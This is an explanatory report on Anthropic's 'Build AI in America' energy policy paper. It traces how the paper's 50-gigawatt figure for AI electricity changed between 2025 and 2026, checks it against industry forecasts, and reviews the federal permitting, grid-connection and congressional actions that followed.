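# Anthropic's "Build AI in America" report and its argument for 50 gigawatts of AI power

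## What is the report, and where did the 50-gigawatt figure come from?

*Build AI in America* is a 33-page policy report on the electricity that artificial intelligence will need in the United States. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published it in July 2025 and dated a plainer version of the same text 21 July. Anthropic wrote the report mainly for the executive branch and stresses that the President and federal agencies could carry out most of the proposals without new powers from Congress.

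Anthropic expects the US AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028, much of it to train the most capable models. It argues that the country is not on track to supply that power, largely because permits and approvals for power lines and grid connections take years. It also argues that the federal government already has the legal authority to speed them up. Without the power, Anthropic argues, companies would build their largest data centers abroad and the United States could lose its lead in AI.

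### Power, capacity and AI workloads

A watt measures the rate at which something produces or uses energy, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. One large nuclear reactor supplies about a gigawatt. The biggest American nuclear plants, which have several reactors each, reach roughly 4 to 4.5 GW. New York City needs about 11 GW in the peak summer months (Stepler, 2026, *How much energy does AI really need?*), so 50 GW is about four and a half times as much.

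Capacity is the most power that a plant can produce, or a data center can draw, at one moment. Energy is the total produced or used over time. Data centers that drew 50 GW all year would use 438 terawatt-hours, around a tenth of American electricity consumption, though few facilities run at full capacity all year. Power plants vary much more in how close they run to capacity. A nuclear plant runs near capacity most of the time, while a solar farm reaches it only in strong sun and averages perhaps a quarter of it. Fifty gigawatts of solar panels would therefore produce much less energy than 50 GW of data centers running day and night would use.

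AI companies use this power for training and inference. Training produces a model. In 2025, companies trained the largest models mostly inside single data centers, where thousands of physically linked chips work on the same job, so training needs an enormous supply of electricity in a few places. Inference runs the finished model for its users. Each use takes little energy compared with a training run, but the total grows with the number of users. Because users notice delay, Anthropic expected companies to spread inference over many smaller data centers close to their customers.

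Supplying power to a data center requires several construction projects and approvals. A power plant generates the electricity, and transmission lines carry it over distance. Interconnection joins the plant, or a large user, to the grid. The applicant waits in a queue, the utility tests whether the grid would stay reliable, and someone builds any upgrades needed. According to Anthropic, a new power plant usually waits four to six years, and a new transmission project takes more than ten years on average to complete. The data center itself takes up to two years to build. A company can start sooner at partial capacity by generating some power on its own site ("behind the meter"), but it cannot run at full capacity until all the construction and approvals are complete. The report is urgent because Anthropic, counting back from 2028, concluded that a gigawatt-scale training site needed its preconstruction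 approvals by 2026.

### How the figure changed

Anthropic had been using the number for months by then. In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. In its submission of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) suggested that the government consider setting a national target of 50 "additional gigawatts of power dedicated to the AI industry" by 2027.

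Anthropic based the target on a projection that by 2027, training a single frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) would take networked clusters of computers drawing about 5 GW. Several companies would each need that much, and inference would require more. The same passage also gives a looser figure, that the country must add "tens of additional gigawatts" within three years, a period that runs into early 2028. Anthropic repeated the firm target on its website as an additional 50 GW of dedicated power by 2027. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) described that as enough to run a large city, though it is roughly four times what New York City needs.

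The figure reached Congress on 25 June 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, appeared before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. That morning, Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025) carried an interview in which Clark said China was well placed on power because it was "building tons of nuclear plants". His written evidence, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), made three main recommendations: control exports of advanced chips to China, fund federal testing of AI models, and put AI to work in federal agencies faster. Energy appeared in an addendum, as the last of five items, with Anthropic's estimate that the US government would need to build 50 GW of "net new generation capacity" by 2027 to put American industry in a position to lead.

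"Net new generation" means power plants, as opposed to data centers or grid connections, and "net" means that a plant replacing a retiring one does not count. Read literally, the sentence also means the government would build the plants. That is probably loose drafting, since in March Anthropic had asked officials for a target and faster permits.

*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's official transcript, shows that Clark did not mention energy in his spoken opening and discussed it only when members asked. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, asked whether the Manhattan Project was a fair comparison for the AI contest with China. Clark said the comparison was partly misleading, because private companies had created the frontier of AI, but also useful, because the United States should keep the core resources, energy and computing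 power, at home. Torres then asked whether the country could win the race without energy. Clark replied, "Energy is essential, and without it, we lose this race."

Torres then said that China had built more than 400 GW of new capacity in 2024, against a little over 50 GW in the United States, and that a budget bill then before Congress would all but repeal the tax credits for clean energy. According to a *Politico* analysis he cited, losing the credits would endanger nearly 800 planned projects with a combined capacity of about 156 GW. He asked whether it was wise to restrict the supply of energy in the middle of such a race. Clark answered, "We estimate that we need 50 gigawatts of power by 2027", explained that "we" meant the AI industry, and said that with a need that large it made sense to look at all options. He could not speak to individual power sources. Torres asked what share of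 new American capacity came from clean energy, and Clark did not know. Torres put it at 90 percent, added that solar was the fastest source to deploy, and called the restriction "deeply self-destructive".

Clark gave the number but didn't answer the question about the tax credits. Torres made the stronger argument. Anyone who needs 50 GW within about two and a half years has a strong interest in the sources that can be built fastest, and the endangered projects totaled 156 GW, about three times Clark's figure. Developers abandon many planned projects, and much of that capacity was presumably solar and wind, but even at a quarter of its rated capacity it would average 39 GW.

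Later in the hearing Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, asked Clark for the number one thing the country was failing to do. Clark said that "the fundamental thing is power", ranking it ahead of computing power and government work on safety standards, though it had earlier appeared at the end of an addendum. When Moran asked how to get more power onto the grid, Clark advised working backwards from a goal of 50 GW of net new capacity "for use by Frontier AI in 2027" and identifying the obstacles. Over the morning, the 50 GW was variously described as being for American industry in general, for the AI industry, and for frontier AI, which is only part of that industry.

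Clark testified almost four weeks before the date on the report, so his testimony is a forerunner of it and does not cite it. He could have returned to the subject when committee members sent him written questions. One, from Representative Haley Stevens, recalled his warning that outdated procurement and energy infrastructure could delay the government's use of AI. Clark (2025) replied in *Questions for the Record* on 10 September 2025. He discussed procurement but did not mention energy in that answer or any other.

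In *Investing in energy to secure America's AI future*, a statement from an energy summit in Pennsylvania on 15 July, Anthropic argued that the country controlling the energy for frontier AI would shape innovation and democratic values. The statement called for more power but gave no figure for it.

In the report, published the same month, Anthropic wrote that the US AI sector was "on track to require at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028", which moved the deadline back a year. It also dropped the words "additional" and "net new", writing instead that the country must be prepared to "operate" at least 50 GW for AI, a total that would include data centers already running. Its forecast for a single training run changed from 5 GW by 2027 to 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028.

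The report does not explain these changes or mention the March target. When the White House published its AI Action Plan later in July, Anthropic responded with *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, which cites the submission and the report in the same paragraph without mentioning the difference.

Anthropic loosened the wording again in February 2026, when it pledged to cover the increases in electricity prices that its data centers cause. It wrote that the AI sector would need at least 50 GW "over the next several years". The page shows no date, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* (2026) places the announcement on 11 February. The vaguer phrase probably didn't mean that Anthropic was backing away from 2028. Five weeks later, Stepler reported, Anthropic's national security lead, Benjamin Della Rocca, told an audience at Carnegie Mellon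 University that the sector needed at least 50 GW by 2028.

| Date | Statement | Quantity | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic, submission to the White House | 50 GW additional, dedicated to AI | 2027 |
| 25 June 2025 | Clark, written testimony | 50 GW of net new generation | 2027 |
| 25 June 2025 | Clark's answer to Torres | 50 GW of power for the AI industry | 2027 |
| 25 June 2025 | Clark's answer to Moran | 50 GW of net new capacity for frontier AI | 2027 |
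| July 2025 | Anthropic, the report | At least 50 GW of capacity for AI | 2028 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, pledge on prices | At least 50 GW of capacity for AI | "over the next several years" |
| March 2026 | Della Rocca at Carnegie Mellon | At least 50 GW of capacity for AI | 2028 |

### A target, a forecast and a condition

Anthropic asked for less power in July than in March, and by a later date, although both figures were 50 gigawatts. The March target was 50 additional gigawatts by 2027, on top of what AI data centers already used, while the July figure was a total for 2028 that included existing use. "At least" allows for a higher number but commits Anthropic only to 50 GW.

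The figure's meaning also changed. In March it was a construction target, which could be unrealistic or missed but not false. The target was ambitious. By Torres's count, the whole country added a little over 50 GW in 2024, so Anthropic was proposing that the United States build roughly a normal year's worth of power plants for a single industry within three years.

The July figure is mostly a forecast of demand. Testing it means adding up the capacity of American AI data centers at the end of 2028, and power plants matter only indirectly. If those data centers can draw 50 GW by then, and plants that already existed in 2025 supply 20 GW of it, the forecast will have come true with only 30 GW of new generation, far less than Clark had told Congress was necessary. But Anthropic made its expectation of 2 GW and 5 GW training runs conditional on the United States unlocking "its energy sector's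 potential". That makes the forecast of demand hard to separate from a forecast of supply, and a shortfall in 2028 could mean either that the industry wanted less power or that it could not get what it wanted.

In its list of key facts, Anthropic wrote that the country would require 50 GW "to sustain its AI leadership", and Clark argued in his written testimony that American industry would be badly placed to lead without that much generation. These are claims about what would happen with less power, so counting data centers can't settle them. The answer depends on what China builds, how much each country's chips can do, and whether a country with 35 GW of AI capacity would in fact fall behind. American industry may well be on course to use 50 GW and still be able to keep its lead with much less.

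In the report's appendix, Anthropic gives dates by which the government and developers might finish permits, power lines and data centers. It calls these dates "notional targets" that "are not forecasts". It doesn't label the 50 GW figure this way, so a reader could fairly take it as a prediction in the executive summary and as a requirement in the key facts on the next page.

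## How was the figure calculated, and has it held up?

Anthropic calculated the 50 gigawatts in two ways. The first takes the American share of the power that AI is forecast to need worldwide, and the second multiplies the power that a single training run will need by the number of companies. The report gives the inputs for both calculations but omits most of the arithmetic, which is easy to reconstruct.

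### From world forecasts to an American total

Anthropic lists four forecasts for 2028. In 2023 the equipment maker Schneider Electric estimated that AI data centers would need 14 to 19 GW worldwide. In March 2024 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, forecast about 80 GW worldwide, including 56 GW in the United States. RAND, a policy research institute, extrapolated from chip production in 2025 and got 117 GW worldwide. The Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that all American data centers would need 74 to 132 GW.

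Anthropic cites the International Energy Agency (IEA) for the claim that the United States accounts for almost half of data center power use, and uses that share to get from a world total to an American one. If "almost half" means 45 percent, the American share of RAND's 117 GW is about 53 GW, which fits "at least 50". But Anthropic had been using the 50 GW figure, with a 2027 deadline, since March, so it may have gathered these forecasts to support a number it already had.

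The forecasts also measure different things. SemiAnalysis counted only IT power, which runs chips, servers and networking. Cooling and other building loads typically add 20 to 40 percent at peak, based on the multipliers in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a running survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. SemiAnalysis's 56 GW would therefore mean 67 to 78 GW for whole sites, well above Anthropic's figure.

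Berkeley Lab's range covers ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and it describes capacity rather than average use. The laboratory first calculates annual energy use, which at the low end is 325 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 37 GW averaged over the year's 8,760 hours. If data centers use about half of their capacity on average, 37 GW of use needs 74 GW of capacity. In the laboratory's latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) attribute the low rate of use to backup requirements and maintenance. They also warn that the generation a data center needs differs from the grid connection it requests. Treating 74 GW as the amount of new power plant capacity required would badly overestimate the need.

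The weakest input is the American share, because "almost half" describes data centers of every kind and AI is more concentrated in the United States. In SemiAnalysis's own numbers, 70 percent of AI power is there. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the country held about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) includes a scenario, driven by chip sales, in which the United States adds 207 of the 325 GW (64 percent) added worldwide between 2023 and 2033. In Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), North America also accounts for 64 percent of the power proposed in the first half of 2026 for sites over 100 megawatts (MW), down from 80 percent in 2025.

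A US share of 64 to 75 percent of RAND's forecast would be 75 to 88 GW, so Anthropic's total of 50 GW was conservative compared with its own sources.

### From one training run to the same total

The second calculation starts with a single training run. Anthropic expected a state-of-the-art run in 2028 to take a 5 GW data center, so four or five American companies at the frontier would need 20 to 25 GW for training. Anthropic adds that many experts expect inference to use at least as much computing and energy as training. Doubling the training figure gives 40 to 50 GW, so the total reaches 50 only if there are five companies or if inference uses more power than training.

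The experts Anthropic cites for the 5 GW run gave a range of 2028 to 2030, and Anthropic used the earliest year. Its calculation also leaves out experiments, the trial runs researchers do before committing to a final one.

Berkeley Lab also splits power differently between the two uses. Using information from the research firm Omdia, Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35 percent of the power of American AI servers in 2024 and will take roughly 20 percent in 2030. A straight line between those points gives 25 percent in 2028. If training needed 20 to 25 GW that year, the total would be 80 to 100 GW. If the total were 50 GW, training would get 12.5 GW, enough for two and a half runs of the size Anthropic described. Anthropic's total and its training forecast are therefore hard to reconcile under that split, and the newer evidence supports the total much better than the training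 forecast.

### The total against newer evidence

At the end of 2025, worldwide power demand from AI was still well below the 2028 forecasts. Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold by each chip's maximum power, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. Running at full power, all the chips would need about 30 GW. If the United States accounts for 64 to 75 percent of that, its share is 19 to 22 GW.

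Epoch AI's survey of individual sites, which uses satellite images and permits, allows a rough estimate for late 2026. The 99 AI data centers in the survey, most of them American, have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW including cooling. In September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites then in the survey had an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing. If the same percentage held for power and for the larger set of sites, the world would have about 46 GW and the United States 30 to 35 GW. The error could be large. The 13 sites since added must have raised the survey's coverage, which would lower the total, but older chips outside the survey probably use more power for the same work, which would raise it.

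From there, reaching 50 GW by the end of 2028 would take another 15 to 20 GW in two years. BloombergNEF estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new demand from data centers of any kind in one year. The grid alone could barely supply the added power, so part of it would have to come from on-site generators. Developers have announced 124 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers, but BloombergNEF found target dates for only 56 percent of that capacity.

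The forecasts for all data centers have to be converted into forecasts for AI. Smith and colleagues expect American data centers to use 464 TWh in 2028, an average of 53 GW. If data centers use half their capacity on average, that requires 106 GW of capacity. They expect AI servers to account for 55 percent of data center energy in 2030, and applying that percentage to 2028 gives about 58 GW of capacity for AI. The percentage is probably a little high for 2028, but it also excludes the energy used to cool the servers.

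The laboratory's forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 148 GW of capacity. The model counts every custom AI chip as if it went to an American data center, and it ignores any shortage of grid power. Such forecasts can change considerably. Estimated use in 2024 was 192 TWh, at the low end of the laboratory's earlier range, and forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 have fallen by as much as half since the earlier edition. Forecasts of revenue from those chips rose because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful units.

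BloombergNEF now expects American data centers to reach 118 GW by 2030, 52 percent more than it expected in December 2025, with more than half of that capacity going to AI. Smith and colleagues cite a range of roughly 390 to 800 TWh for data centers' electricity use that year, from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) projects that American AI data centers will reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. If they grew at a constant percentage rate from about 20 GW at the end of 2025, they would pass 50 GW in late 2028.

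The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* gives the slowest of these projections, with electricity use at AI-focused data centers worldwide tripling by 2030. If American capacity grew at that pace from 2025, it would reach only about 39 GW by the end of 2028.

| Source | Published figure | Rough US capacity for AI |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 56 GW of IT power for AI in the US, 2028 | 67–78 GW in 2028 |
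| RAND | 117 GW for AI worldwide, 2028 | 53 GW in 2028 at a 45% share, 75–88 GW at 64–75% |
| Smith and colleagues | 464 TWh for all US data centers, 2028 | 58 GW in 2028 |
| Ostrovsky | 100 GW for AI in the US, 2030 | 50 GW in late 2028 |
| IEA | Use at AI-focused data centers triples worldwide by 2030 | 39 GW at the end of 2028 |
| BloombergNEF | 118 GW for all US data centers, 2030 | More than 59 GW in 2030 |
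| EPRI | 390–800 TWh for all US data centers, 2030 | 49–100 GW in 2030 |

Fifty gigawatts by the end of 2028 looks more likely than not, though a delay of about a year would not be surprising for construction. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build only half of the proposed sites over 100 MW, and only half of those to reach their planned power, so that about a quarter of the planned total comes into use. BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest American projects belong to companies that have never built a data center. Stargate, OpenAI's building program, had 0.3 GW operating in April 2026 out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

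Epoch estimates that the sites it tracks consume 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so 50 GW of data centers would draw an average of 30 to 40 GW.

### Are single sites growing fast enough?

Anthropic forecast 2 GW data centers for single training runs in 2027 and 5 GW ones in 2028. In early November 2026, Epoch ranked New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, as the largest site, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, was second with about 946 MW. By late November, Epoch had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put it first.

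Epoch found that the record had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Two years at that rate is 2.4 doublings, or a factor of about 5.3, which would take the record from 1,037 MW in early November to about 5.5 GW in November 2028. The largest site would then slightly exceed Anthropic's forecast.

The data centers under construction suggest slower growth. Epoch lists a planned data center only after construction has started, and the largest on its list in November was Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, due to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. Cooling and other loads would bring the total to 2.7 to 3.2 GW, a little over half of what Anthropic forecast. Going from 1,037 MW to 2,263 MW in about 18 months would be a doubling every 16 months. A developer could still start or enlarge a site in time, and Epoch's estimates are approximate, falling within a factor of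 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. But Anthropic allowed up to two years for construction, so work on a 5 GW site for 2028 would have to start very soon.

The forecast for 2027 is closer. Colossus 2 should reach 1.531 GW of IT power that year, or 1.8 to 2.1 GW for the whole site.

An older trend comes closer to current plans for 2028. In 2025 Epoch found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers were doubling every year and projected that the largest would need 9 GW in 2030. Halving that for each year back to 2028 gives 2.25 GW, almost exactly the IT power planned for Fairwater. Anthropic's 5 GW was about a year ahead of that trend.

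Power figures also understate the growth in computing. According to Epoch AI, the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months, faster than its power, because newer chips do more work per watt. A 2.3 GW site in 2028 will be able to train much larger models than one of the same power could have in 2025.

### How much power does one training run need?

A large data center is not necessarily used for a large training run. Epoch notes that companies can divide a data center among many jobs, and it lists SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2.

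In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations (elementary calculations) to train. One way to relate this to power is to consider a 1 GW site full of H100-class chips, the Nvidia generation that dominated sales in 2024. This example assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including overheads, and achieves 40 percent of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

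- One gigawatt divided by 1.4 kilowatts is about 714,000 chips.
- At 40 percent use, they do about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations a second.
- They complete 10²⁶ operations in about 350,000 seconds, or four days.

Colossus 2 has newer chips, with the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, and under the same assumptions would need two days. A company willing to train for 100 days could do the same training run with about 40 MW. Over the same 100 days, a 5 GW site of H100-class chips would do about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations, more than a hundred times as many as most of the 2026 Claude models each took to train.

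In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir_Nesov pointed out in a reply that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If one of them took ten times that many, a 100-day run would still need only about 400 MW of H100-class chips, a fifth of what Anthropic forecast for 2027.

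Other companies may also need more computing power for training. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Still, Ostrovsky gives about 10²⁶ operations as typical of recent frontier training across the industry.

McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. *Build AI in America* had stressed that capabilities grow predictably with the computing and energy used in training. Both can be true, but better algorithms let a company surpass the best existing models without a training run as large as the report predicted.

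### What is the rest of the power for?

Ostrovsky reports that Epoch estimates final training runs made up less than 25 percent of spending on computing for research and development at each of three companies, OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models.

Anthropic's own accounts suggest the same. Its filing for a stock market listing shows $8.9 billion of computing costs in the first half of 2026, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If research and development took two thirds, and final training runs took less than a quarter of that, as at the other three companies, then final runs took less than 17 percent of Anthropic's computing bill. Even so, Josh You found in *Anthropic’s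 compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the bill is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Inference takes up a larger share of computing outside the frontier companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. This helps explain how research can dominate Anthropic's costs while Smith and colleagues assign most AI server power to inference.

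Inference also needs a lot of spare capacity, because companies must install enough servers for the hours when demand peaks, and many of those servers sit idle at other times. Smith and colleagues assume that inference servers will average only 20 percent of their maximum computing intensity in 2030, compared with 80 percent for training servers. They stress that nobody has good measurements of this. If inference servers averaged 30 percent and idle servers drew more power than assumed, data centers would use about a fifth more energy in 2030 with the same capacity.

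So Anthropic was roughly right about the total but probably wrong about what would use the power. Ostrovsky writes that training runs could still grow to need 10 GW by the end of the decade on current trends, and that companies could link several data centers by fiber-optic cable to supply it. For now, experiments and inference account for most of the demand, and companies can spread both over many sites, so delivering 5 GW to any one place is less urgent, even if the country needs all 50 GW.

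## What did the report ask the government to do, and what was done?

"Build AI in America," published in July 2025, argued that a large training site meant to run by 2028 needed its permits by 2026. That left about a year and a half to get them. Connecting to the grid can proceed during construction, but at the usual pace a power plant that joined the queue that July would not be connected until mid-2029 at the earliest, and a new transmission line would not be ready until after mid-2035.

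The long queue for power plants matters much more to developers who need new generation than to those who can draw on existing plants. Anthropic thought few places would have transmission lines that could deliver gigawatts of extra power.

### Trading local zoning for federal review

Anthropic proposed that the Defense and Energy Departments lease land for data centers in the West, close to land that the Bureau of Land Management could lease for power plants. It proposed federal land because the state and local zoning reviews that developers face on private land don't apply there. Anthropic calls these reviews especially onerous and ranks them among the most common reasons that energy projects fail. The federal government can do little to speed them up.

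A federal lease is subject to a different law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their decisions. Those reviews can also take years, but federal agencies control the pace, which is an advantage for the developer.

Anthropic listed several ways to speed up the reviews. In a programmatic review, an agency studies the general effects of data centers once, before anyone has picked a site, and later examines only the details specific to each site. A categorical exclusion waives further review for a class of projects that normally have no significant effect. Agencies can also reuse old studies, such as the Bureau's 2024 review of solar power on more than 30 million acres.

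State authorities would still issue Clean Air Act permits for projects on leased federal land, which matters for anyone planning to burn gas. Anthropic also found no exemption that clearly applied to AI under the laws protecting wetlands and historic places, and advised choosing sites where those laws would cause few problems.

### Power lines and grid connections

State regulators normally approve transmission lines, even lines that cross state borders. A line that stays on federal land does not need their approval. For other lines, Anthropic pointed to section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which lets the Energy Department become a partner in a private project. States can regulate a federal agency only where Congress has waived the agency's immunity. The act contains no such waiver, so the department can approve a line in place of the state.

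Section 1222 applies only in the territory of two federal power agencies, though a 2021 law gives the Department of Energy similar powers. In a discouraging precedent, the department approved a line from Oklahoma to Tennessee under section 1222 in 2016 and ended the partnership in 2018, before construction. But Anthropic had shorter lines in mind, running several dozen miles within one state.

"Build AI in America" aimed to cut the wait for interconnection from 4–6 years to 2–3. Utilities would do most of that work. They could test projects in batches, automate the tests, auction places in the queue or give priority to projects critical for national security. Faster tests shorten only part of the wait, because someone still has to build the grid upgrades that the projects are found to need.

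Anthropic suggested two last resorts in case utilities could not connect sites to the grid fast enough. The Defense Production Act lets the President prioritize some orders for goods and services for national defense, and Anthropic argued that a grid connection is such a service. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order temporary connections in an emergency, including one caused by a sudden rise in demand. These emergency orders need renewal every 90 days, which makes them risky to rely on for a site that costs billions of dollars.

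The second group of proposals concerned inference, which needs power in many places. Anthropic wanted faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear plants. It also wanted national transmission corridors where the Energy Department could speed up approvals, though it conceded that these were unlikely to help by 2028. It suggested a goal of 2,000 miles of new lines a year, compared with the 55 miles of high-voltage line built in 2023. It also asked for loans to transmission developers and component makers, federal reserves of transformers and turbines, and more training for electricians and other energy workers.

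### The target dates

Anthropic's appendix gives dates for projects on federal land, assuming that the government adopts the proposals and equipment arrives on time.

| Project | Leases or proposals settled | Main reviews and approvals | Construction finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data centers | December 2025 | June 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Solar plants and storage | December 2025 | June 2026 | January 2028 |
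| Transmission lines | December 2025 | June 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Gas plants | December 2025 | Late 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Geothermal plants | December 2025 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |

Even on these optimistic dates, new gas and geothermal plants could finish most of a year after the data centers they were meant to supply, and the gas dates leave out the wait for turbines. Solar with storage is the only new generation in the table that would be ready in time. Anthropic argued for letting developers choose any power source, which mattered because some sources would be ready sooner than others on its own schedule.

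### What the executive branch did

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, two days after the date on the plainer version of Anthropic's report. According to White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*, the plan states that environmental permitting and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure at the necessary speed. President Trump signed an executive order on data center permits the same day.

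Two days was too short for the report to have shaped either document. Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its March submission, but that overlap is weak evidence of influence because much of the policy was already under way. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease land for gigawatt-scale AI data centers. Trump began simplifying NEPA reviews that month, and in April the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites for data centers.

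Trump's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), revoked Biden's but kept the idea of using federal land. It covers AI data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, along with the equipment and power supplies they depend on. A project can qualify through its size, a commitment of at least $500 million, its importance to national security or a designation by one of four cabinet secretaries. Trump gave agencies ten days to identify existing categorical exclusions from environmental review that could help these projects, and told the White House's environmental council to coordinate new ones. Agencies must also presume that federal money does not by itself make a NEPA review necessary if it covers less than half of a project's cost.

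The order omits several of Anthropic's other proposals, including a programmatic NEPA review of data centers, the use of section 1222 and measures on interconnection. It does provide for a programmatic review under the Endangered Species Act, covering ten years of common construction work. The order's list of power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" sources, but not solar, the source that best fit Anthropic's timeline.

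The order was also slower to take effect than its deadlines suggest. Many parts required agencies to change existing regulations, and lawyers at Beveridge & Diamond warned in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that this would take a long time and probably lead to lawsuits. Anthropic was right that the President could act without new powers from Congress, but using his existing powers still required following set procedures.

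The Energy Department moved faster on land. On 24 July 2025 it chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, five months ahead of Anthropic's December target. But Anthropic also wanted the companies that would use them chosen by then, and the department did not ask for proposals until the autumn, which left little time. Only the Idaho site is in the West, where Anthropic had hoped to pair data centers with large areas of federal land for power.

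### Connecting large users to the grid

Federal action on interconnection started three months after the report and relied on a power Anthropic had not listed. On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the independent agency that regulates interstate transmission, to consider new rules for connecting large users. He used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the Secretary propose rules to FERC. The proposal covered users above 20 megawatts, and FERC asked for comments on whether it could complete studies within 60 days for users that agreed to cut their consumption when the grid was short of power.

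Wright's proposal conflicted with a long-standing division of authority. FERC oversees how power plants connect to interstate lines, while states have mostly overseen how customers, including data centers, connect. States would therefore challenge a federal rule for data centers.

FERC began with individual regions. According to its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026), in December 2025 it told PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to write clear rules for co-location, in which a data center connects directly to a power plant. In January it approved a special process for large users at the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. On 9 June 2026 it accepted a faster track at PJM for a limited number of new power plants, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

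The main action came on 18 June 2026, when FERC issued orders to all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, which with their members serve nearly two thirds of the country's electricity demand. Each operator had 60 days to defend its existing rules for large users or propose new ones (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). FERC raised the threshold to 50 megawatts and encouraged studies lasting 60 to 90 days. It also asked operators to consider studying a data center together with the power plant meant to serve it.

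This was less than the administration had sought, as Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. Wilson and Li argue that separate orders should withstand challenges from the states better than one national rule would. They expect shorter queues in the long term but little immediate benefit for data centers.

Events in the following months support that expectation. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large users. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that one reason was that PJM's proposal to cut off users who lacked matching new generation intruded on state authority. The major operators filed new proposals on 16 November, five months after the June orders. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that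 PJM now wants to study large users and power plants together in a single one-year review.

A one-year review would be a large improvement and could bring the total wait within Anthropic's two to three years if upgrades took no more than two years. But it would come late for 2028, since a project that entered the process in early 2027 and needed three years would connect in early 2030.

### Congress acts in December 2026

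The broadest change came from Congress, whose action Anthropic had treated as mostly optional. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act 62–33 in November 2026, the House passed it 249–176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it on 3 December. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul in decades of the permitting process for federal energy and infrastructure projects.

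The act limits how long lawsuits can last and narrows reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act, according to Geman (2026), in *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*. It also expands federal power to route and approve some large transmission lines, which addresses the same state-level delays as Anthropic's section 1222 proposal. Other provisions aim to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) adds that environmental reviews face deadlines of one or two years. Congress had already set one- and two-year limits for NEPA reviews in 2023, so the time saved will depend partly on how strictly agencies keep to them.

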